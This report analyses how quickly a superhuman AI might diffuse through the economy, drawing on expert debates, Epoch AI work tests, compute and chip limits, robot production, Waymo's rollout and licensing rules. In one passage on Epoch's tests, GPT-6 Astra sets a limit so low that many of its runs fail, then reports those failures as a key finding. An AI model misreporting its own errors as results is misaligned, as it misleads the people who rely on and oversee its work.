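Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts that steam and electricity took decades to change the economy. He expects generative AI to change it faster because it can spread over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Robin Hanson quotes this argument on Overcoming Bias and rejects it. He writes that adding economic value with AI takes much more than that, and that many people who have tried have found it hard.

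The surveys fit both views. Existing networks and plain-language interfaces help explain why generative AI reached American workers so much faster than computers did, but workers use it for only about one work hour in twenty. Today's chatbots already have both advantages, so neither would help a superhuman model spread faster than they have. McAfee's reasons suggest that people would try a superhuman system quickly, but offer little evidence of how much work they would give it.

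Price slowed the spread of steam power for decades, but it should slow superhuman AI much less. David Roodman and Lynette Bye, writing for Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that AI's price falls 13-fold a year. The cost of steam power in British textile mills fell by about 60% between 1830 and 1870. At the estimated rate, AI's price would fall that much in four to five months.

The newest models are still expensive. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) remarks that Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes an office-work test in which Fable 5 cost over $31 a task and the cheapest model about $0.04. If the price of work of Fable 5's quality falls 13-fold a year, the same task will cost about $2.40 after one year and $0.18 after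 two. A high launch price might therefore delay many customers by a year or two, but probably not by decades.

### AI that does its own installation

American factories got the full benefit of electric motors only after people redesigned the machines and the buildings. A superhuman system could do much of the equivalent work itself, such as reading a company's old databases, writing the software to connect them, drafting new procedures and teaching the staff. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests, as a possible reply to people who expect slow change, that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced employers to restructure jobs.

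Today's models can do small projects of this kind. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2, in a single prompt, to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to light the keys and read the knob, and wrote six games.

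Company systems are harder for AI to work on. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of the jobs its researchers give them that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run its models, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Mollick also didn't need anyone's permission to reprogram his keyboard, whereas in a company somebody has to give the AI access to the payroll, and departments may disagree about whose customer records are right.

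An AI that could install itself would shorten a company's reorganisation but not make it instant. Suppose a reorganisation takes three years, with two spent on design, programming and training, and one on getting people to make decisions. Even if the AI did the first two years' work instantly, the reorganisation would still take a year. That would be much faster than reorganising for electricity was, and it is the best reason to doubt that AI would spread as slowly as earlier technologies.

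### AI as a remote worker

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks employers would have to reorganise very little to use a capable AI, because they could take it on as they take on a person. In a December 2025 essay, he argued that AI workers would be easier to bring into a company than human ones because they could read all its messages and documents in minutes and share what they learned with each other. Hiring people is also risky, since a bad candidate can look like a good one, but an employer that has found one good AI worker can copy it.

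The ability to copy AI matters most for spreading experience. Second Thoughts cites Patel's suggestion that Google could one day make a million copies of AI versions of its star engineers, including their judgement and unwritten knowledge. No earlier technology allowed this. When a factory learned to use electric motors well, its rivals had to hire away its engineers or work it out for themselves.

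Copying is more limited between companies. An AI that has spent six months learning an insurer's pricing rules can be copied across that insurer, but the insurer won't want a copy working for its competitors, so each company would still have to teach its own AI. General skill at the job can spread freely, but a superhuman system would already have that on its first day.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that companies will still have to evaluate an AI carefully and fit it into their workflows. This is surely right for current models, but less clear for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Companies regularly hire people they don't know and find work for them within weeks, and a TED-AI should be at least as good as a new employee at finding out what the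 company wants.

An employer can discipline or sue a person and knows roughly how people fail, but it would have to learn how an AI fails. If every copy of the AI has the same flaw, thousands of employers could discover it on the same day.

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel predicts that AIs will make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, though he doesn't expect the change to be complete in a year or two. The 99% includes soldiers and police officers, so reaching it would require robots as well as software.

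### New firms run by AI

If established companies won't change, new ones might take their customers. A startup has no old workflows to redesign or staff to retrain. Second Thoughts mentions nimble startups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws.

In a small version of this, Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects are getting money, before the projects go out to bid. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. It also wrote a marketing plan and set prices.

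AI can already do much of the desk work of starting a company. The hard part of most businesses comes later, when they have to persuade strangers to pay. Even a very good company takes time to grow. If AI-run firms start with 1% of a market, they need 5.6 years to reach half of it if they double their share every year, or 3.6 years if they triple it.

Established companies may respond long before then, since losing even a tenth of their customers would frighten most boards. The threat should be strongest in fields such as software and marketing, where customers can switch easily. It would be weaker in fields such as hospital care, where a newcomer needs buildings, licences and a reputation.

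### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed argument for slow change. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, and they expect its economic effects to take decades. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into the invention of a method, the development of products, early adoption, and adaptation. A language model belongs to the first stage and an AI code editor to the second. He says the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

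Each stage also depends on the later ones. Developers learn what is wrong with a product by watching people use it, so they can't finish the early stages in a laboratory before releasing it. Second Thoughts illustrates this with two systems from related companies. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's driverless cars took about twenty years to develop, because its engineers had to test each improvement on real roads.

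Whether this would slow a superhuman system depends on what it already knows when it goes on sale. Much of a company's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, so no training run can include it. An experienced clerk, for example, knows which supplier always sends the wrong invoice and which manager dislikes surprises. A superhuman worker would have to learn these things by asking and watching, as a new employee does, and colleagues who expect it to replace them may be reluctant to share what they know.

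Errors by earlier AI systems are another obstacle to fast adoption. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. People who remember such failures will want a long trial before they trust the next system. A superhuman system might be reliable from the start, but customers can't know that when it goes on sale.

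Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. They think that as AI takes over more tasks, more human jobs will consist of telling it what to do and checking its work. They expect market forces to bring this about, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good for business. This argument gets weaker as the AI gets better. Once the AI makes so few mistakes that supervision costs more than it saves, a company that only cares about profit will stop supervising it. People would then stay in charge only where the law, insurers or customers required it.

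People might well insist that humans stay involved in some jobs. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a medical researcher, whose job includes running experiments on people. They say society shouldn't and won't let an AI do that by itself, however capable it is. This is partly a recommendation, so a country that ignored it could move faster. But it shows that whether AI can do a job sometimes depends on what people will permit.

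Hanson expects AI to take as long to spread as earlier general-purpose technologies, and says he doesn't need to follow its technical details to predict this. He worked on AI during an earlier boom and has watched others come and go. During the dot-com boom, he writes, enthusiasts dismissed economists who predicted the same for the internet, and the economists turned out to be basically right.

History is a sensible place to start, but an argument that ignores the technology's details would lead to the same forecast for a slightly better spreadsheet as for a system that can do every desk job. The details matter because a superhuman AI could do some of the reorganising itself. One of Hanson's commenters concedes that AI might someday be smart enough for this, but thinks it is a long way off. Hanson is also predicting when AI will noticeably affect economic growth or the share of people who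 work, and a technology could be in nearly every office well before that.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written by people from both sides, lists points they agree on. One is that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. Another is that rare but persistent errors could keep AI failing at routine tasks until at least 2029, even while its overall economic impact grew as large as the internet's. Their disagreement is therefore more about when strong AGI will exist and whether people will let it act than about what would happen afterwards.

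On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the slow view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This gap is one of capability, so if developers close it, the slow view will rest only on the argument about people and organisations.

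### Amodei's one to five years

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei predicted that AI models would improve quickly and then spread through the economy much faster than any previous technology, but not instantly. A large company has to get a new tool past its lawyers and security staff, find the money, and persuade managers who don't follow AI closely. In May 2025, Amodei had told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

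Amodei's range is very fast by historical standards. Suppose AI had replaced 1% of those jobs when he spoke, and that its share follows a logistic curve towards 100%. If it reached half in five years, the slow end of his range, it would go from 10% to 90% in about 4.8 years. Electric drive in American factories took about 31 years to make the same rise, more than six times as long.

The forecast must also allow time for models to become good enough to replace junior staff, and then for employers to start using them. If the models are not good enough until 2028, employers would have about two years left to adopt them. Amodei is well placed to know what his customers complain about, but like other AI company leaders, he has a financial interest in selling shares.

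### Slow customers or weak models?

Patel thinks people blame slow diffusion to avoid admitting what the models can't do. He points out that knowledge workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies take in a tiny fraction of that. OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 was at most a thousandth of those earnings. He argues that if AI could do the same work, employers would rush to buy it.

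Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new studies (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

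In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff graded AI models' work by the standards they apply to human work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

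In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to run unattended.

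Other tests of realistic work give similar results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects such as architecture and video. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a set of long expert assignments from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Test | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's staff tasks, November 2026 | the work meets the standard for an employee | no task |
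| Remote Labor Index | the work is at least as good as a paid freelancer's | 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% at launch |
| AA-Briefcase | the work meets every criterion, in a messy office project lasting weeks | 3% of tasks |
| GDPx, early November 2026 | the model completes an expert task, usually within eight hours | 12% of tasks |

The second and third results are for Fable 5, which came out in June, and newer models would probably do better. Even so, the table supports Patel. An employer that declines to replace its staff with these models is making a reasonable decision.

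A worker has to get nearly everything right, so an average score of 82% is further from success than it may sound. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

This arithmetic is simplified, since real requirements aren't independent and some are much harder than others. But it shows how steady progress could have little visible effect for years and then make a model useful quite suddenly. Going from 65% to 82% hardly changes how often a person has to fix the work, while going from 82% to 99% makes fixes far less frequent. This is another reason not to extend today's adoption curves to a superhuman system.

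But weak models can't be the whole explanation, because some customers get far more out of the same technology than others. OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case. By mid-October, more than two-thirds were running at least four agents at once, and agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher's agents would have cost about $2,400 a day. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would rather give up 40% of their team for three months than lose the best coding agents.

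OpenAI's staff use AI heavily, but they have the best possible conditions for it. They built the agents, and their work involves a lot of code, which is what AI does best. Few other employers would spend $2,400 a day per employee on AI. Even at OpenAI, the agents finish only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The evidence therefore suggests that the main reason AI hasn't taken over whole jobs is that it can't do them. For smaller tasks that it does well, such as answering technical questions, the main obstacle is more often the customer than AI's abilities. The large differences in use between people in the same occupation also suggest that AI's abilities are often not the main obstacle.

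### If a model passed the test

Suppose a new model scored 100% on Epoch's tasks next spring. Patel would expect employers to start using it for whole jobs within months, and spending on AI to climb towards what they now pay people for the same work. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect no sudden change. They think AI becomes useful one field at a time, as developers build products and learn what each kind of customer needs, so it should be hard to tell from economic statistics when a model passed a general test.

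Epoch has already seen this happen with one small task. Its researchers dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same for other tasks as models pass the threshold. This is some evidence for faster spread, but Epoch is a small organisation of people who study AI, and a bad chart does it little harm, so adoption by a hospital or a bank would be stronger evidence.

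Passing wouldn't settle the argument by itself either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that the tasks in three tests of office and freelance work are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession. Patel could explain slow adoption by saying that the test had missed some ability the job requires, and Narayanan and Kapoor could explain fast adoption by saying that the job had been unusually easy to automate. A more informative measure would be the time between the first acceptable AI result and unattended use, across many tasks and ordinary employers. The fast side is right if that delay is usually a few months, and the slow side is right if it is ten years even for work that AI plainly does better.

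### Closing the monthly accounts

At the end of each month, a company's accountants match payments to invoices, estimate costs that haven't been billed yet, look into odd entries and give the finance director figures to approve. All of this happens on a computer, so a superhuman AI should be good at it.

Today's models can do parts of the job. The best score for finance workflows on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* is 65%. On the GDPx finance tasks, nearly every model scored zero. In one task, a fund is buying most of a snack company, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Accounting involves both finance workflows and searching for facts, since somebody has to find out why £4,000 went to an unfamiliar supplier before anyone can record the payment properly.

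In a fast scenario, a company buys a TED-AI and gives it a login on Monday. By Tuesday it has read five years of accounts and connected the bank's records to the sales system. It then redoes the last 24 monthly closes from the archive, and the finance director compares its figures with the originals. It closes the next three months' books alongside the accountants, and in the fourth month it works alone.

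In the slow version, the company waits a year for its accounting software supplier to offer the AI as a product. Lawyers and security staff need another six months. The accountants then spend a full year checking everything the AI does, because the annual accounts raise problems that the monthly ones don't. After two and a half years, the AI does most of the work, and an accountant still reviews it.

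| Cause of delay | Does a superhuman worker remove it? |
|---|---|
| Learning accounting rules and the company's software | yes |
| Connecting the bank, payroll and sales systems | mostly, but someone must grant access |
| Matching payments and investigating odd entries | yes, if the explanation is in the records |
| Learning the company's unwritten habits | partly, since it has to ask people |
| Waiting for late invoices and stock counts | no |
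| Showing that it is reliable | partly |
| Deciding to buy it and what to do with the accountants | no |
| Approval by the finance director | no |

Most of the remaining delays come from waiting for other people, so they also limit the finished system. If closing the books takes ten working days, and four of those are spent waiting for late invoices, colleagues' answers and approval, the process will still take four days even if an AI does the rest instantly.

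The two sides could differ most on how long it would take to show that the AI is reliable. If a system has made no serious mistakes in n independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it gets fewer than one in a hundred monthly account closings wrong would therefore take about 300 closings without a serious mistake. A single company closes its accounts 12 times a year, so it would need 25 years. But 300 companies using the same model could collect that record in one month if they shared their results. Earlier machines also built up a shared record this way, though each factory's wiring was different. Companies' ledgers differ too, so a record from shops may not show how reliably the model would close a shipyard's accounts.

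Approval is different because the finance director signs both to catch mistakes and to show the bank and the shareholders whom to hold responsible. A superhuman AI could make those figures much more accurate without giving the director any reason to let it sign instead.

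## What physical and legal limits would slow deployment after release?

After release, the supply of chips would limit how many copies of a superhuman AI could run. Figures published in 2026 imply that the newest chips could run between 2 million and 700 million AI workers at once, compared with about a billion office workers worldwide. That capacity is more than tripling every year, so a chip shortage would probably delay deployment in office work by a few years at most. Deployment in physical work could take much longer because it requires building robots. Licensing and approval rules could also slow deployment in some professions, since better software doesn't meet those requirements by itself.

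### How many copies could run at once

*Counting AGIs* estimates the size of an AI workforce by dividing the available computing power by the amount that one AI needs. In terms of chips:

copies running at once = chips × output per chip ÷ output each copy needs

Output here means tokens, the pieces of text that a language model writes, each about three-quarters of a word long.

For the first two quantities, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips had been sold by the end of 2025, making up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. It then models how fast they could run Kimi K2.6. A chip can serve many users at the same time by loading the model's parameters from memory once and using them for everyone's next token. But it also has to load data for each user's documents and earlier conversation, so long requests slow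 it down. Together, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of background, 6 billion with 25,000 (typical of coding agents), and 0.5 billion with 128,000.

Epoch AI adjusted these figures to match 111 real test runs, which cut the estimate for a rack of 72 GB200 chips from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second for the shortest requests. NVIDIA's page of test results, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, lists about 486,000 for a different large model on the same kind of rack, so the estimate is in the right range.

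The third quantity is the least certain. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A copy would therefore need to use 28 to 278 tokens a second to keep pace with one person.

| Case | Output per chip, tokens a second | Each copy needs, tokens a second | Copies at once | Compared with 1 billion office workers |
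|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (long documents, wordy model) | 150 | 278 | 1.8 million | 0.2% |
| Middle | 1,800 | 88 | 70 million | 7% |
| High (short requests, concise model) | 5,900 | 28 | 720 million | 72% |

The figure of one billion office workers is a rough estimate from *Compute as People*, by the newsletter writer caseymilkweed. The high case is unrealistic for most jobs because they require an AI to keep track of a lot of background information, as it would when handling insurance claims.

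A person works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, while these copies could work all of them, so 70 million copies could do the hours of about 290 million full-time employees if enough of the work can wait until night. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that an AI writes code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, but is no faster at clicking through ordinary desktop software, where agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

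The table leaves out the other 60% of the world's AI computing power, so its totals are too low. It also treats the counted chips as only serving customers, whereas Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training. These two errors roughly cancel out. A larger source of error is that a superhuman model may need far more computing power per token than Kimi K2.6. If it needed ten times as much, every figure in the fourth column would fall by a factor of ten.

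A newer estimate, from Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), is based on how many AI chips manufacturers can build with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. These chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best current models, or billions on efficient open-weight models, according to the range given in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Running 24 hours a day, seven days a week, the 33 to 171 million agents could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

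If only one company has the superhuman system, its own chips matter more than the world's. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by then at about 20 million. In the middle case, with half its chips serving customers, OpenAI could have run 7 to 8 million copies, equal to less than 1% of the number of office workers worldwide.

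A company with a much better product could rent more computing power, as Anthropic did when it agreed to take over an entire data centre from its rival xAI. It could also make the model more efficient. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the fictional leading company runs about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of its computing power. But that figure assumes large efficiency gains that the AI helped to find.

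### Who gets the copies when there aren't enough

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the supply of tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand at current prices was growing about tenfold. The hourly price of renting a chip had already risen by about 30% that year, and Anthropic had cut users' quotas at busy times and encouraged them to work off-peak.

If chips were scarce, which jobs superhuman AI did first would depend on its price. Suppose an hour of its work costs $5 to provide, but at that price employers want four times as many hours as the chips can supply. The seller can raise the price until demand matches supply. If the new price is $40, a company will still use the AI in place of an engineer who costs $75 an hour, but not in place of a clerk who costs $20. The best-paid desk workers would then face competition first, even if the clerk's job is easier to automate.

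But the clerk's employer might not need the best model. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models in a shortage, while the largest models go to work that justifies their price. Ordinary AI could then spread quickly while superhuman AI remained scarce.

The world's roughly 30 million software engineers make up about 3% of its office workers, but they could use up much of the supply of AI tokens. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If every programmer who already uses AI daily used it as intensively as staff at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, according to Epoch AI. With the longest requests, the newest chips can produce only 500 million tokens a second.

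### How fast the cap is rising

New hardware is multiplying the number of copies of a fixed-size model that can run by about 3.4 each year. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods also make models three times as efficient to run each year. Together, the two would multiply the number of copies by about ten a year. The table shows how long it would take to reach a billion copies from the end of 2025.

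| Starting point | New hardware only | New hardware and better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low case, 1.8 million | 5.2 years | 2.7 years |
| Middle case, 70 million | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

A model that needs ten times the computing would take about two years longer on hardware growth alone, and about one year longer with both. So chips would be the main limit on the use of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) that went on sale in 2028 only if it were very expensive to run or the build-out slowed.

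The world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown even faster. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that it grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's newest chips have more memory and faster links between them, which suits long tasks. A gain this large probably won't be repeated soon. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, by Epoch AI's calculation, one GB300 chip does as much of this work as eight of the older H200s, but the next generation will do only 2.2 times as much as the GB300. In a test with one large model, the GB300 produced only about half the output that Epoch AI had calculated.

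Memory is the tightest constraint now. Agents constantly reread what they have already seen, and all of it has to stay in fast memory. Making this memory takes about three times as many silicon wafers as making the same amount of ordinary memory (Lee, 2026, *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*). The manufacturer Micron has already contracted most of next year's supply, and Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that the company expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

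Electricity is another limit. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, cooling and other equipment bring a data centre's total draw to roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Local opposition also makes sites harder to find. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, describe protests in many American communities over electricity prices, water and the environment.

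Newer chips do much more with the same power. NVIDIA says a GB300 system can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. That is a vendor's best result on one model, but even a fraction of that gain would let a data centre with a fixed power supply run many more copies by replacing its chips.

Limited funding may slow the growth of AI infrastructure. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five large technology companies made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% in a year. Four of the five now invest more than their operations bring in, so they need outside capital. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is close to 1% of world GDP. If that spending doubled each year, it would reach about 8% after three years, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically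 faster.

### Robots

Even a TED-AI would need a robot to change the sheets on a hospital bed. A company can copy software in minutes, but each robot needs motors, gears, a battery and time on a production line.

The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024. Most of these are arms that repeat a fixed movement. Humanoid robots could in principle take over a wider range of human jobs, but the research firm Omdia estimated that only about 13,000 were shipped in 2025. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that humanoid shipments would reach 1.4 million a year by 2035, which would require shipments to double about every 18 months from their 2025 level.

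*AI 2027* imagines much faster growth. In its race ending, a superintelligence uses investors' money to buy existing factories and convert them to make robots, which help build more factories. The scenario compares this with the Second World War, when American carmakers switched to making planes and tanks. It also notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. An economy run by robots might therefore double in less than a year if it had enough raw materials.

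The wartime record partly supports this, but it also shows how long conversion takes. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941 and reached about one aircraft an hour in 1944. That took three years even with a proven design and a government that could direct steel and workers to the factory. A superintelligence might avoid many of Ford's planning mistakes, but it would still have to wait for machine tools.

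Car factories could add substantially to robot production. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year. If a robot took as much factory work as a car, a tenth of that capacity could make 9 million robots a year. Increasing production from 13,000 robots a year to 9 million would take between nine and ten doublings, or more than nine years at one doubling a year and almost five at two. At that rate of production, making 100 million robots would take another 11 years.

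Car plants converted to build humanoid robots would also need precise gearboxes, screws and bearings in larger numbers than they make now. Many of the robots' motors use rare-earth magnets, and when China restricted exports of these in April 2025, Elon Musk said the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot. A superhuman AI might design a motor that doesn't need these magnets, but until then robot makers depend on mines and refineries that take years to open.

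Robots have also had far less data to learn from than chatbots. In *Science Robotics* in 2025, the roboticist Ken Goldberg described a "100,000-year data gap", based on how long a person would need to read the text that trains a large language model. No comparable record of physical movement exists. A fleet of 100,000 robots could in theory collect 100,000 years of experience in one year, but somebody would have to pay for them while they still worked poorly. This objection is the most likely of the three to weaken as AI improves, because better learners need less data (people, for example, learn to drive in weeks).

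### Waymo

Waymo's driverless cars already do better than human drivers on an important safety measure, but they are still spreading one city at a time. Waymo opened the first driverless taxi service for the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Fortune reported in November 2026 that its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. At that rate, Waymo would give about 0.2% as many rides in a year as the 11.3 billion trips Uber provided worldwide in 2024.

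According to Fortune, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. This is the company's own analysis, but the sample is large, and only a huge error would reverse the result.

Waymo faced restrictions despite that figure. On 11 November 2026, California barred it from freeways after several of its cars drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one had no fix yet.

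A self-driving car with a low injury rate may still fail to recognise a closed road. Human drivers make that kind of mistake too, but the police can stop the driver responsible. Waymo's cars share their software, so regulators may restrict the entire fleet over a fault in a few cars.

Three kinds of delay have slowed Waymo down:

| Cause | Example | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | cars that misread a construction closure | a better driving system |
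| Capital | vehicles, depots and chargers for each new city | more money and more factory capacity |
| Permission | permits, and the freeway ban | a good record, and officials willing to accept it |

Comparing states helps separate legal limits from other causes of delay. In California, Waymo got a permit to test cars without a driver in October 2018, but the state's utilities commission didn't approve round-the-clock paid driverless service in San Francisco until August 2023. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017 and stops its cities from banning them, yet the public in Austin couldn't ride in a Waymo until March 2025. Regulators therefore may not account for all of the delay in California. In Austin, Waymo had legal permission for more than seven years, but either wasn't ready to drive there or chose to spend its money elsewhere first.

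A superhuman driving system could remove most of the technological delay, but companies would still have to build the cars, and the system would help them get permission only once it had a driving record for officials to review. An AI that works entirely on a computer needs less capital to expand, since it can enter a new city without a depot.

### Licences, liability and approval

Many professions allow only licensed people to do certain work, or require a licensed person to take responsibility for it. An AI can often do the work if a human accepts that responsibility. In May 2025, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to recover small debts through the courts. Named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces, and the system needs the client's approval before each step. This arrangement lets AI into the profession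 quickly, but a firm can grow only as fast as its solicitors become willing to accept responsibility for work they haven't checked.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States to personally certify its financial reports. They can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

Companies also can't pass the blame to the software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada owed only a few hundred dollars, but a company held liable in the same way for a wrong diagnosis could owe millions. Employers would want insurance against that, but insurers need a history of claims to set a price,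 and a new superhuman system would have none.

In medicine, the product itself often needs approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 89 days to authorise IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to detect an eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. It received the application on 12 January 2018 and authorised the system on 11 April. The company had already tested the system on 900 patients with diabetes, so the whole process took longer than the FDA's review.

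Approval didn't bring rapid adoption. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, but Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, found only about 15,000 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy in a large database that ran to June 2023, five years after the authorisation.

The FDA approves a medical device for a stated use. A superhuman AI doctor that reads scans, diagnoses infections and adjusts drug doses might need evidence for each of these uses, and new evidence whenever the developer updates the model. The FDA can agree to some kinds of updates in advance, which avoids a new application each time. But a more capable system would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

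Governments can grant permission in stages. In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's approval. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could renew prescriptions in that class on its own.

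## What do forecasters and economic models say about the speed of adoption?

The typical AI expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, more than three times today's share. Results from economic models of more capable AI vary far more, from a barely noticeable effect by 2030 to economic growth of 15% a year. They vary mainly because of different assumptions about how much of the economy's work AI takes over, and how soon.

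### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all labour would be automated by 2116. Sarma and colleagues write that the later date depends on economic deployment as well as capability. If so, the 69-year gap would be roughly the time AI needs to spread.

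The wording of the survey doesn't support this reading. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". One asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close together.

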